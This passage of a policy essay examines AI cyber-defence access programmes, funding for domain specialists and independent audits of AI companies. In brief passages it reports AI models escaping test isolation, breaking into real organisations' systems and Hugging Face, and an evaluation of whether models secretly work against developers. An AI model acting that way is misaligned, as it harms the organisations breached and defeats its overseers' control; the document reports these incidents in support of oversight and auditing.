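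Officials could also misuse a government list for political ends. Castro worried that a future administration could turn the executive order's procedures into an approval system for AI models. Officials who control access could likewise drop a company because it or its home government had annoyed them. Published criteria and written reasons would make this harder to hide, but only a law that courts can enforce would give the company much protection.

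The last objection, that a published list would guide attackers, is true of only some lists. A rule that puts water-control vendors ahead of payroll software gives attackers no useful information, since they were already disrupting waterworks in July. Naming the organisations that have access is riskier, partly because attackers could work out which ones lack it. Publishing a ranking of named organisations by how badly they need help would be the most dangerous, so officials should show each applicant only its own score.

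## Could funded access for domain specialists protect the systems left out?

A rule that ranks organisations by how many people depend on them leaves out anyone who doesn't run a system, such as a researcher who takes infusion pumps apart to look for flaws. In an April essay on Schneier on Security, Lie and Schneier called for "structured access" for academic researchers and domain specialists (experts in one kind of system), such as control-systems engineers and specialists in medical-device security. They also called for funded access for academic and civil-society researchers, and argued that fifty companies can't replace the expertise of a whole research community.

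A grant would let a friendly specialist search a pump controller or a medical device for flaws before an expert attacker does. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the safeguards on the company's generally available models block most cyber work, so a subscription alone would not be enough. Lie and Schneier left the details open, including who would pay and who would choose the researchers.

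### What would a grant have to cover?

Suppose a control-systems engineer and a security researcher spend a year searching one widely used pump controller for vulnerabilities. In this invented budget, their pay is $400,000. Use of the model costs $100,000, enough for five searches like the one that found the old OpenBSD flaw. Another $100,000 buys controllers, pumps and sensors, because the team should not test attacks on a plant that is supplying drinking water. The last $100,000 pays for a secure laboratory, background checks and legal advice. Free use of the model would save the team only a seventh of the $700,000 total.

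The laboratory has to be secure because the team will store working attacks on equipment that thousands of towns still use. Its network should connect to no outside system except the model. OpenAI's models have got around controls meant to isolate them, so a spare room at a university would not be secure enough.

Vetting has to suit the people who apply. An engineer who has spent twenty years programming chlorine pumps may have none of the certificates or publications that Anthropic asks for in applications to its Red Team Access. Pairing the engineer with a security researcher would partly solve this, and the two would probably find more together.

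Legal protection matters because many licences forbid customers to reverse-engineer the software. US copyright law also restricts breaking the digital locks on a device. It has an exemption for good-faith security research, but the government reconsiders it every three years. A grant can pay for a lawyer, but a written promise from the manufacturer not to sue would protect specialists better.

The team also needs paid time after the search ends. Someone has to show the manufacturer how to reproduce each flaw, then test the new firmware on the laboratory's equipment before a waterworks installs it. Anthropic's backlog of open-source flaws shows how quickly findings pile up when there is plenty of money for searching and little for this follow-up work. For the same reason, funders should not reward researchers by the number of flaws they report.

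Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's 2025 experiment with Claude came close to this arrangement. According to Anthropic, the experiment's model water plant is one of several test platforms the laboratory operates for CISA, so the public had already paid for the equipment. Other specialists could borrow such a plant for much less than it would cost to build their own.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

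The open letter that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August called for AI companies to provide funding and training. According to Axios, it also called for governments to fund cyber defence, and for the companies to give defenders their most capable models to respond to attacks during major incidents. This emergency access would work better if the companies had already vetted and trained some specialists. Otherwise, engineers would have to learn to use the models during an attack.

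A week later, on 3 September, OpenAI promised $1 billion in support through Daybreak for Frontline Defenders. The commitment covers subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships, and its American part is called Daybreak for America. OpenAI wants recipients to use the subsidised access within six months, by early March 2027.

The $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out. A utility can't use it to hire an engineer or buy a spare controller, and the credit may cost OpenAI much less than $1 billion to supply. The six-month target also measures the wrong thing, because a utility could use up its credits on scans that nobody has time to read.

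Operators, non-profits and "supporting organizations" can all apply, so a civil-society research group could qualify, and a university laboratory might. But OpenAI describes the programme as help for defenders with few resources, and it has not set aside a share for outside researchers who want to study equipment they don't own.

The most promising part for small operators is a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which shares threat information with thousands of American public bodies, including utilities and public hospitals. OpenAI will combine access with guided training and practical help for a first group of public-sector and water defenders, but it has not disclosed the group's size. StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of local governments in which 80% of respondents had fewer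 than five dedicated security employees. A model that produces fifty findings a week would add to the work of a team that small unless somebody helped sort through the findings.

In a separate announcement on government access the following week, OpenAI promised to approve every verified government entity for Daybreak Blue at half price. Daybreak Red, the tier for proving that an exploit works, stayed at the standard price. A specialist would need Daybreak Red to prove a flaw to a sceptical manufacturer.

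The programme reached Ukraine later in September. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pledging over $1 billion in subsidised tokens for the partnership. OpenAI had called its earlier $1 billion a global commitment, so this may be the same money. Dmytro Kushneruk, a Ukrainian consul general, said the aim was to make human defenders faster, for example by finding the important entries among thousands of log records. After years of Russian attacks, Ukraine has people to do this work, so the tokens may be more useful there than in a town with no security staff.

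Anthropic's October programme, the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, works through intermediaries instead. The eleven founding partners, as CyberScoop's *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (2026) lists them, are mostly consultancies and security companies:

- **Consultancies:** Accenture, Booz Allen, Deloitte and PwC.
- **Security companies:** CrowdStrike, Dragos, Insane Cyber, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks.
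- **Equipment makers:** Hitachi and Rockwell Automation.

This programme is closer to what Lie and Schneier wanted than OpenAI's credits are, because Dragos and Rockwell employ the kind of control-systems engineers they had in mind. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hitachi will share its operational technology expertise and join working groups. But none of the eleven is a university or a charity, and none mainly makes medical devices. The programme starts with power, water and transport, so a specialist in infusion pumps would have to look elsewhere for help.

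The other weakness is that it is unclear who pays, a question Sabin raised at the launch. If the partners pay, they will presumably pass the cost on to their customers, and a village waterworks that can't afford Deloitte today still won't be able to. If Anthropic pays, partners could include poor utilities at little extra cost, although the announcement doesn't require them to.

### Has the help reached small operators?

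The companies' figures mostly count who has access or who attended a meeting. OpenAI said in September that 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, but the examples it gave were cybersecurity companies, defence organisations and law enforcement. It also said that the utilities at its second gathering came from 40 states and the District of Columbia, and together served more than half of the US population. A few dozen large utilities could serve that many people, so the figure doesn't show whether any village waterworks attended.

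OpenAI says the teams it helped after the summer's attacks on water systems checked code and settings, developed patches and confirmed that the fixes worked, while the systems kept running. This is encouraging, but OpenAI did not say how many utilities took part or how many flaws they fixed.

When Anthropic (2026) announced the October programme, it wrote that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It also acknowledged that critical infrastructure is hard to defend "in many ways that AI cannot fix". Anthropic says it has given models and technical support to more than half of US states, under a programme for state and local governments that began in June. That doesn't show how much of the help the states passed on to their waterworks.

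Much better evidence about small operators comes from DEF CON Franklin, a project that matches volunteer security experts with small water utilities and did not depend on restricted models. The DEF CON hacker conference and the University of Chicago launched it with the National Rural Water Association in late 2024. By August 2026, it had sent 27 volunteers to 21 utilities in seven states, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The volunteers changed default passwords, mapped networks and wrote plans for responding to an attack, which almost none of the utilities already had.

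In Wilder, Idaho, a volunteer guided Chelsie Johnson, the superintendent of public works, through a list of improvements. She then taught officials from neighbouring towns to use a second proof of identity when they log in. Johnson runs the town's services with two or three people, and her first concern is making sure 1,500 residents have water in the morning. Some other utilities dropped out of Franklin because lead pipes or chemical pollution took up all their time.

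Franklin apparently had enough willing experts. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it had recruited nearly 450 volunteers, more than sixteen times the number it had sent out. The organisers kept the project small at first, and not every volunteer will have suited every plant, so the gap does not show that 400 useful people were idle. But a funder who pays for more specialists will also have to pay for waterworks staff to have time to work with them.

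Franklin has since tried to reach more utilities through shared suppliers. In August it helped launch the Water Watch Center, through which five security companies offer to monitor small utilities' networks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, when the software detects a possible attack or vulnerability, the company sends the utility a report. The utility can then fix the problem itself or call a volunteer. *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026) reports that more than 100 water systems in 26 states had contacted the center by late November. This is good progress for three months, but those systems are only about 0.2% of the country's community water systems.

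### What would $1 billion buy for water systems?

The University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy cites a count of about 50,000 community water systems in the United States, over 91% of which serve fewer than 10,000 people. The Cyber Readiness Institute gives a figure of 156,000 for all public water systems, which also include places such as schools and campsites with their own supply. Community systems are the better basis here because they serve people where they live.

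If OpenAI divided its whole $1 billion equally among the community water systems, each would get $20,000. Using the wider count, each system would get about $6,400. Both figures are far too high, because OpenAI also intends the money for power companies, local governments, banks, open-source projects and other countries. If water got a tenth of the money, each community system would get $2,000.

Even so, $20,000 is a useful sum for comparing three options: giving the money to operators, paying specialists to search products that many operators share, and sending specialists from one waterworks to the next.

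An operator with $20,000 in credits could pay for roughly one search on the scale of Anthropic's OpenBSD search. Most small utilities have no source code to search, but they could use the model to check settings and look for odd entries in their logs. Somebody at the utility would still have to run the model and act on the results.

The cost per site is much lower when many sites use the same product. If 2,000 waterworks use the pump controller that the two specialists spent a year examining, the $700,000 search costs $350 per waterworks. A hundred such projects would cost $70 million, or 7% of the billion. Large manufacturers should arguably pay for this work, since they sold the equipment. Grants would do the most good for small manufacturers, and for old products that thousands of plants still use but their makers no longer support.

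If a travelling specialist costs $200,000 a year, including travel, and spends a week at each of 40 waterworks, each visit costs $5,000. Visiting all 50,000 systems once would take 1,250 specialists one year and cost $250 million. The table compares the options using these invented figures.

| | Credits for operators | Search of a shared product | Travelling specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per waterworks | $20,000 | $350 | $5,000 a visit |
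| Most useful for | Checking logs, settings and the operator's own code | Finding flaws in controllers that many plants use | Finding hidden modems, changing passwords and planning for attacks |
| Value against the July 2026 attacks | Some, if staff used the model to look for exposed controllers | Little, because the attackers needed no new flaw | Probably high at plants visited beforehand |
| Main limit | Staff time | Operators have to install the patches | Finding enough specialists |

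On these numbers, a hundred product searches and a visit to every community water system would together cost $320 million, less than a third of OpenAI's commitment. That seems a better use of the money than giving each operator $20,000 in credits, but OpenAI would have to provide most of it as cash.

Money alone would not produce 1,250 people who understand both pumps and computer security. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* similarly says that many operators need more workers who understand the physical systems they are trying to protect. A sensible programme would start with the plants most exposed to the internet and train more people as it went. It could also let one specialist advise several neighbouring towns, as Johnson has started to do without pay.

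### Would more users mean more misuse?

Thieves could steal any extra account, or its owner could misuse it. If each account had a one-in-a-thousand chance of misuse in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one case would be about 5% with 50 accounts and 63% with 1,000. Domain specialists may also be riskier than the average user, because a dishonest specialist with funded access would have both expert knowledge and a powerful model, the combination in Lie and Schneier's worst case.

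Supervised facilities are the best reply to this objection. The specialists would travel to a laboratory and use the model on its machines, while staff monitored their requests and checked what they took away. If ten laboratories served the same 1,000 people, and each had a 0.5% chance of a serious leak per year, the yearly chance of at least one leak would be about 5%, the same as with 50 separate accounts.

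Those figures assume that supervision works, and a careless laboratory could do more damage than a careless researcher because it would hold many unrepaired flaws. Travel would also discourage some people, and a hospital scanner is hard to move to the laboratory. A reasonable compromise would be to keep exploit-building inside the supervised facilities and let specialists do less dangerous work at home, such as reading code or checking a device's settings. Anthropic already separates these tasks in its access tiers.

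Refusing specialists access also leaves controllers unexamined, which remains a problem for as long as plants use them. The extra danger from giving a vetted specialist access shrinks with time, because anyone can use open-weight models without approval, and as those models improve, a hostile expert will need an access programme less.

### Could public grants replace company credits?

Credits tie their recipients to the company that issues them. A waterworks that builds its routines around Daybreak this winter may face the full price in the spring, or have to start again with another model. Franklin found that most of the earlier free services that security companies offered waterworks were useless to them. Some required an expensive device, and others a paid consultant to interpret the data.

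A cash grant would avoid much of this, because the recipient could spend it on any approved model or on an engineer's time. It is also easier to keep specialists independent than operators, since specialists on a one-year project can change models when it ends. Funders could require them to store findings and test scripts in a form that works with any model.

Company funding also leaves the company to decide who gets help. OpenAI warns on its application form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, that applying does not guarantee eligibility, funding or access to a model. It asks applicants what they protect and how credits would help, but gives no standard for comparing the answers. A researcher who depends on the company for next year's credits may also hesitate to publish evidence that its model misses flaws in medical devices.

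Publicly run grants would move the choice of whom to fund from AI companies to a panel. A panel that included control engineers, clinicians and security researchers could compare proposals and publish its reasons. The AI companies would agree beforehand to give model access to everyone the panel funded, unless they had a specific security objection. Without this agreement, a specialist could win a grant and still have no model to use.

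*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports some of this. It asks Congress to fund security work by local utilities, small businesses and open-source projects. It also proposes government money for academics and philanthropic money for non-profits, though mainly so that they can review the models after release. It suggests a new government-funded research centre with access to the models' weights and training data. A centre trusted with that access could probably also host visiting specialists safely.

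Existing public schemes are much more modest and mostly help operators check their own defences. S&P Global reports that the US Department of Energy funds a programme in which the American Public Power Association assesses the office and industrial systems of local utilities. At the end of August, the White House started a six-month pilot to stress-test water utilities in Texas. The pilot could become a national model (DiMolfetta, 2026, *White House launches water cybersecurity pilot in Texas*). No government appears to have announced grants for outside specialists to search infrastructure equipment for vulnerabilities with restricted AI models.

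Governments can also withdraw funding. CISA ended its agreement with the non-profit that runs MS-ISAC in 2025, a year before OpenAI chose MS-ISAC for its pilot. Foreign specialists could lose access even with funding. A German researcher with a German grant would lose access to Anthropic's models if Washington repeated its June order.

A fund that the AI companies pay into but do not control would be quicker to set up than a new government programme. Anthropic has already given money to open-source security through the Linux Foundation, a precedent for using an intermediary. Companies could contribute cash and use of their models, and an independent panel could start by funding a few dozen projects on controllers and medical devices. The companies would have to commit the money for several years and give up the right to choose who receives it, to protect the specialists if a company changed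 its mind.

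## What could independent auditors check, and who could they be?

Outsiders judge Project Glasswing mostly by figures Anthropic collected and published itself. An independent auditor neither works for the company it examines nor depends on it for income. In April, the essay on Schneier on Security called for independent audits and a legal duty to publish overall performance figures, but did not specify what the auditors would examine.

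An auditor could examine whether the model is as capable as the company claims, how the company chose its partners, and how it runs the programme. Each needs its own audit because a company can do well at one and badly at another. For example, Anthropic may have been right to restrict Mythos Preview but wrong about which organisations should use it.

| | Records an auditor needs | Safe to publish | Keep confidential |
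|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of the model | All test runs, including failures; costs; the model without safeguards | Error rates at each stage; cost per real flaw; comparison with public models | Unpatched flaws and working exploits |
| Choice of partners | Everyone considered; dates, scores and reasons; financial ties | Numbers admitted and refused by sector, size and country; waiting times | Names of refused applicants and their weaknesses |
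| Running of the programme | Misuse alerts; dates of discovery, report and patch | Typical delays; share of flaws patched; number of accounts closed | Requests that got past the monitoring; flaws by product |

### What the 89% figure measures

A company that exaggerates what its model can do keeps a useful tool from defenders for little reason. An auditor should therefore give an older, publicly available model the same budget and see how much worse it does. AISI already tests how well the models attack simulated networks, but defenders also need to know how many false reports they will have to sort through.

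The launch evidence often quoted on this point is that contractors who reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports agreed with its severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues add that the two ratings were within one level of each other in 98% of the reports, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. That is about 176 exact matches, 18 reports one level off and four further off. The essay on Schneier on Security mistakenly gives 198 as the number of times the contractors agreed.

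The 198 reports were probably not a random sample, because Anthropic had already filtered its findings and sent its contractors the most severe ones. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate of agreement is 84% to 93%, but it accounts only for random sampling error and not for this selection.

Later figures suggest the selection mattered. According to Anthropic's update, by May reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws, but only 62.4% to be high or critical. If the model had matched the reviewers exactly on 89% of these findings, at least 89% would have kept a high or critical rating. Either the April sample was unusually favourable or the reviewers had become stricter.

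Even perfect agreement on severity would not measure how often the model raises false alarms. The result could be 89% whether the model wrote 300 reports or 10,000, if it sent 198 to the contractors and threw away the rest. To work out the false-alarm rate, an auditor also needs the reports that the model threw away.

### Why most unfiltered reports could be false

Serious flaws are rare, so even an accurate model can produce mostly false reports. Suppose a large body of software contains 1,000,000 units of code, such as functions, and 100 of them are flawed. The model flags 95% of the flawed units and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones:

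- **True reports:** 95% of 100 = 95.
- **False reports:** 1% of 999,900 = 9,999.

Only 95 of the 10,094 reports (0.9%) are right. The model judged about 99% of the units correctly, but sound units outnumbered flawed ones ten thousand to one.

Filtering can change this completely. The table illustrates this with invented rates. A second copy of the model checks each report and keeps 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. The system then requires a working demonstration of the flaw, and 95% of the remaining true reports and 5% of the remaining false ones pass this test.

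| Stage | True reports | False reports | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scan | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After the second copy's check | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| After the demonstration | 81 | 5 | 94% |

After filtering, the share of findings that are true matches the 94.2% Anthropic reports for those its outside firms have reviewed. A figure that high is therefore possible even if almost all of the unfiltered output is wrong. The real filters may work less well than those assumed here, because a second copy of the same model may repeat the first copy's mistakes.

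This makes the unfiltered rate less important than critics suggested in April, at least for a maintainer who receives only filtered reports. The rate matters more to an organisation that runs the model without good filters and has to check the output by hand.

Filtering also discards real flaws. In the example, the first scan misses five flaws and the filters lose 14 more. An auditor who asked only about false alarms would encourage companies to filter harder and miss more flaws, so the audit should measure both false alarms and missed flaws. Auditors could measure the latter by planting known flaws in a program and counting how many reach the final list.

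### What rates have people measured?

The best results are for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data in the wrong place. A separate tool can detect these errors, so the model does not have to judge its own work. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic reported 112 such bugs in Firefox, found with Opus 4.6, and that all were real. But the tool can't detect every type of flaw. If a pump controller accepts commands without a password, anyone who reaches it can stop the pump, but the tool would not detect this because it isn't a memory error.

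The 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard covers more types of flaw and comes from 6,376 reviewed findings. It includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers decline to fix, so it measures how often a finding is a real bug, not how often anybody needed the report. The firms have also reviewed only 17% of the candidates, prioritizing the severe ones.

Maintainers of the curl project rejected a larger share of reports from Anthropic's OSS Scanner than professional testers did. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) looked at 34 published reports that the scanner had sent to curl. The maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had not yet assessed nine. The testers had found only one wrong report among 97 from an early version of the scanner.

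Both results could be right, since a tester counts a real bug even if a maintainer would reject it as harmless. Curl is also so heavily audited that few flaws are left, which by the arithmetic above would make a larger share of reports false.

Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a similar gap after more than 500 hours of testing for Glasswing. The model produced many findings, but experts found that only a fraction were true exposures after checking whether attackers could reach each flaw and whether existing defences already blocked them. Tenable and VulnCheck both sell security products, so neither is a disinterested auditor.

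An auditor could settle much of this by having a random sample of 400 findings reviewed, drawn from the roughly 31,600 that the outside firms have not reviewed. This would give an estimate of the share that are real, accurate to within about five percentage points. The firms reviewed nearly 200 findings a week between May and November, so they could review the sample in about two weeks, but an independent body should draw the sample and check the verdicts.

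### How could an auditor test the choice of partners?

An auditor could take pairs of similar organisations, one admitted and one not, and remove their names and any mention of financial ties. Specialists would then say which had the stronger case for admission. If they regularly preferred the organisation that Anthropic left out, Anthropic would have to explain why. This could answer Singh's question about CrowdStrike and its smaller rivals, if Anthropic kept records of the rivals it considered.

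The auditor could also compare admission rates for customers and non-customers. If 60 of 100 applicants that already buy from the company get access, but only 30 of 100 other applicants do, chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large. But customers may also have better security teams, so the auditor would have to compare them with non-customers of similar skill. The Federation of American Scientists proposal would forbid choosing a trusted partner because it is a customer, and this test could show whether companies and officials obeyed.

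Neither test would find organisations that nobody considered. To find those, the auditor has to start from the infrastructure. It could list the companies that make the controllers running most American waterworks, then check how many had access, how many had applied, and how many the AI company had ever contacted. This would be the most useful part of the audit for small utilities, because an AI company has little reason to look for its own omissions.

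Publishing totals can still expose an applicant if the groups are too small. If only two makers of chlorine controllers applied and the report shows that one was refused, their competitors can probably guess which. The auditor should merge small groups into larger ones or delay publishing their totals until the model is on general sale.

### How could an auditor check the running of a programme?

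Some customers use the models without data retention, so an auditor can't always check for misuse by reading old requests. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a system that monitors such customers automatically. To test it, an auditor could open test accounts, send a mix of forbidden and legitimate requests, and count how many forbidden requests the system catches and how many legitimate ones it blocks.

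Anthropic has already built part of what an auditor would need to check disclosure times. Its public ledger lists a hash for each of 7,349 findings. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and changing even one letter of the document changes the code. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the ledger shows only the hash and a date until the maintainer is told about the flaw. Anthropic adds the severity ratings after it sends the report, and names the project after the disclosure period ends. Anybody can then recalculate the hash to confirm that Anthropic has not rewritten the finding.

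The ledger is a good way to make a commitment without helping attackers, but it has two gaps. The commitment date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared in public. Anthropic could also leave out a finding, and the ledger wouldn't show the omission. An auditor could close both gaps by receiving each hash on the day of discovery and checking the ledger against the model's raw output.

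Somebody also needs to reconcile Anthropic's totals. VulnCheck found 217 fixed flaws in the November ledger, while the dashboard on the same site counts 629. The gap has nearly doubled since Garrity pointed it out in September. Anthropic has corrected some errors, lowering three totals in November after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates. But in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* in June, Schneier called it a big problem that the company withheld details and asked people to trust it. An auditor could examine the unpatched cases privately and report publicly which total was right.

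An auditor could quite easily check at least one of Anthropic's promises. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that the company would announce any relaxation of its human-review rules before making it. By November, Anthropic had sent maintainers 3,225 reports that the outside firms had not checked, some because the maintainers asked for them. The auditor would compare the dates of the first such reports and the announcements.

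The larger gap concerns flaws that the partners found in their own products. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that Anthropic itself discovers. Anthropic and its partners had reported more than 10,000 serious flaws by May, and an audit against that policy would cover only Anthropic's share. To check whether the rest were repaired, auditors would also need the partners' records. They could sample supposedly fixed flaws, run the original exploit for each against the new version of the product, and ask operators whether they had installed that version.

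### Should companies have to publish totals?

A law could require every company with an access programme to publish the same totals each month, without waiting for a full audit. The most useful would be the number of flaws its models reported, how many a person checked, how many were real, and how many have patches. Each company should also say how long it typically takes to report a flaw after finding it, and count flaws by severity, as judged by somebody other than the model.

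Common definitions matter as much as the duty to publish. If Anthropic counts a duplicate as a real flaw and OpenAI doesn't, their error rates can't be compared. A fixed publication schedule would also stop a company from waiting until its results look good.

Totals like these would help attackers very little. Learning that thousands of flaws remain open across 680 unnamed projects is far less useful to them than learning that one brand of pump controller has three. The bigger risk is that companies would choose work that improves their numbers. A company judged on the share of flaws patched could report mostly easy ones, so an independent auditor still has to examine a sample of the cases behind the totals.

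### Who could do the auditing?

No existing type of organisation suits all of this work. The table gives a rough comparison.

| Auditor | Independence | Security clearance | Skill | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federally funded research centres | Take no money from AI companies, but depend on government agencies | Many staff have it | Strong in cybersecurity and secure testing | Moderate; contracts already exist |
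| Government AI institutes | Take no money from AI companies, but need their cooperation | Available | Most experience of testing these models | Fast, but short of staff |
| Private evaluators | Depend on companies for access and sometimes income | Uncommon | Strong on advanced AI; less on pumps or medical devices | Fast |
| Academics | Freest to publish, though some take company money | Uncommon | Strong in statistics and specialised equipment | Slow |

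Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists favours the research centres, which universities or non-profits run with government money. Examples are MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The NSA currently helps set the test for a covered frontier model and decides which models pass it. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would have a research centre test each model in an isolated facility. The centre would report that the model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined. The NSA's director would still decide whether the model passes.

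The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* estimates that 15 to 30 evaluations a year would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterwards. In later years, each evaluation would cost about $0.7 million to $3.3 million. That is small compared with the $1 billion in credits that OpenAI has promised.

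These centres are well protected from pressure by AI companies because their contracts restrict outside work. They are less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would pay for the tests, and a centre must disclose its activities fully to its sponsor. The proposal describes the centres as "not perfectly insulated" but a significant improvement, which seems right. However, they would test only the model's abilities, and a centre paid by the Defense Department would be a poor judge of whether defence officials had chosen trusted partners fairly.

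Government AI institutes have more experience with the newest models. CIO Dive reports that CAISI, the American institute, has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release, as well as earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. But Liu doubts that CAISI has the budget or staff to test enough models within the 30 days the executive order allows. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Britain's AISI publishes more and has no part in choosing America's trusted partners, but it can't demand records from an American company.

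Another option is a new research centre under the Commerce Department, which the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes. It could specialise in AI from the start. But Commerce issued the June order that cut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so the centre would not be a neutral judge of such orders.

Academics have a good record of finding what official tests miss. *The Risks of Self-Auditing Systems*, a column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, recounts how Volkswagen designed cars that detected an emissions test and ran more cleanly during it. Researchers from West Virginia University drove the cars on ordinary roads and measured pollution up to 40 times the legal limit. They succeeded because they chose conditions that the company did not control. Auditors of an access programme should choose their own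 software and sample of applicants.

Any auditor that runs these models also needs a secure laboratory. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported in July that Claude models had reached the internet from, or while using, a third party's test environment, and had then broken into the real systems of three organisations. Many university departments would struggle to contain such a model, but they could audit the choice of partners without running one.

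Dividing the work is probably the most sensible arrangement. A research centre or government institute could test the models, while academics and sector specialists could examine the choice of partners. A private firm could check disclosure times and repairs if a public fund paid it. The six firms that now review Anthropic's findings do useful work, but their reviews are not independent audits because Anthropic engages them.

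### OpenAI's embedded assessors

The closest thing so far to an audit from inside an AI company began on 16 November, when OpenAI announced agreements with the outside organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards.

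The rules on what Apollo can publish are a useful model for auditing an access programme. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

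Critics think the access is too narrow. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

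OpenAI's stated aims for this first phase are about its models' behaviour and its safeguards, so the assessors are not checking which hospitals or utilities got access or how long they waited. One of the four assessors, Goodfire, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, a role Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

### The dispute over contact with METR

An auditor also depends on employees who will explain what the records leave out, so three dismissals at OpenAI are relevant here. OpenAI had invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and METR published its report in late August. At the start of October, the press reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

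OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the dismissed researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR.

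The three dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, and he says talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Wang had been given that access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported within minutes that she had accidentally opened a sensitive message. They say Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. They also say the company was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while the investigation was under way.

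Outsiders can't tell which account is true because OpenAI has not published its specific findings. A company is entitled to dismiss someone who leaked secrets, even if it has an auditor. But the concern in the letter that others will now hesitate to speak is reasonable either way, since employees don't know exactly what the three did wrong.

The letter also expressed concern that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks later, but the November programme gives assessors less access than Altman had promised. Companies that run access programmes should settle the rules for auditors beforehand. A contract could name the records that auditors may see and let any employee answer their questions in confidence. Somebody outside the company should decide disputes over what counts as sensitive.

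### What do current laws and the Paris Call require?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer can comply by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved. Companies may remove text to protect security or trade secrets, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. A law on access programmes could include the same rule.

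New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it creates a state office to oversee them. Like California's law, it does not require an annual independent audit.

The European Union goes further on testing. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice agree to use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when they can't find a qualified evaluator.

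These laws concern the dangers of a model, and none requires an audit of which organisations got early access. A company could comply with all three without disclosing how many water utilities it had denied early access.

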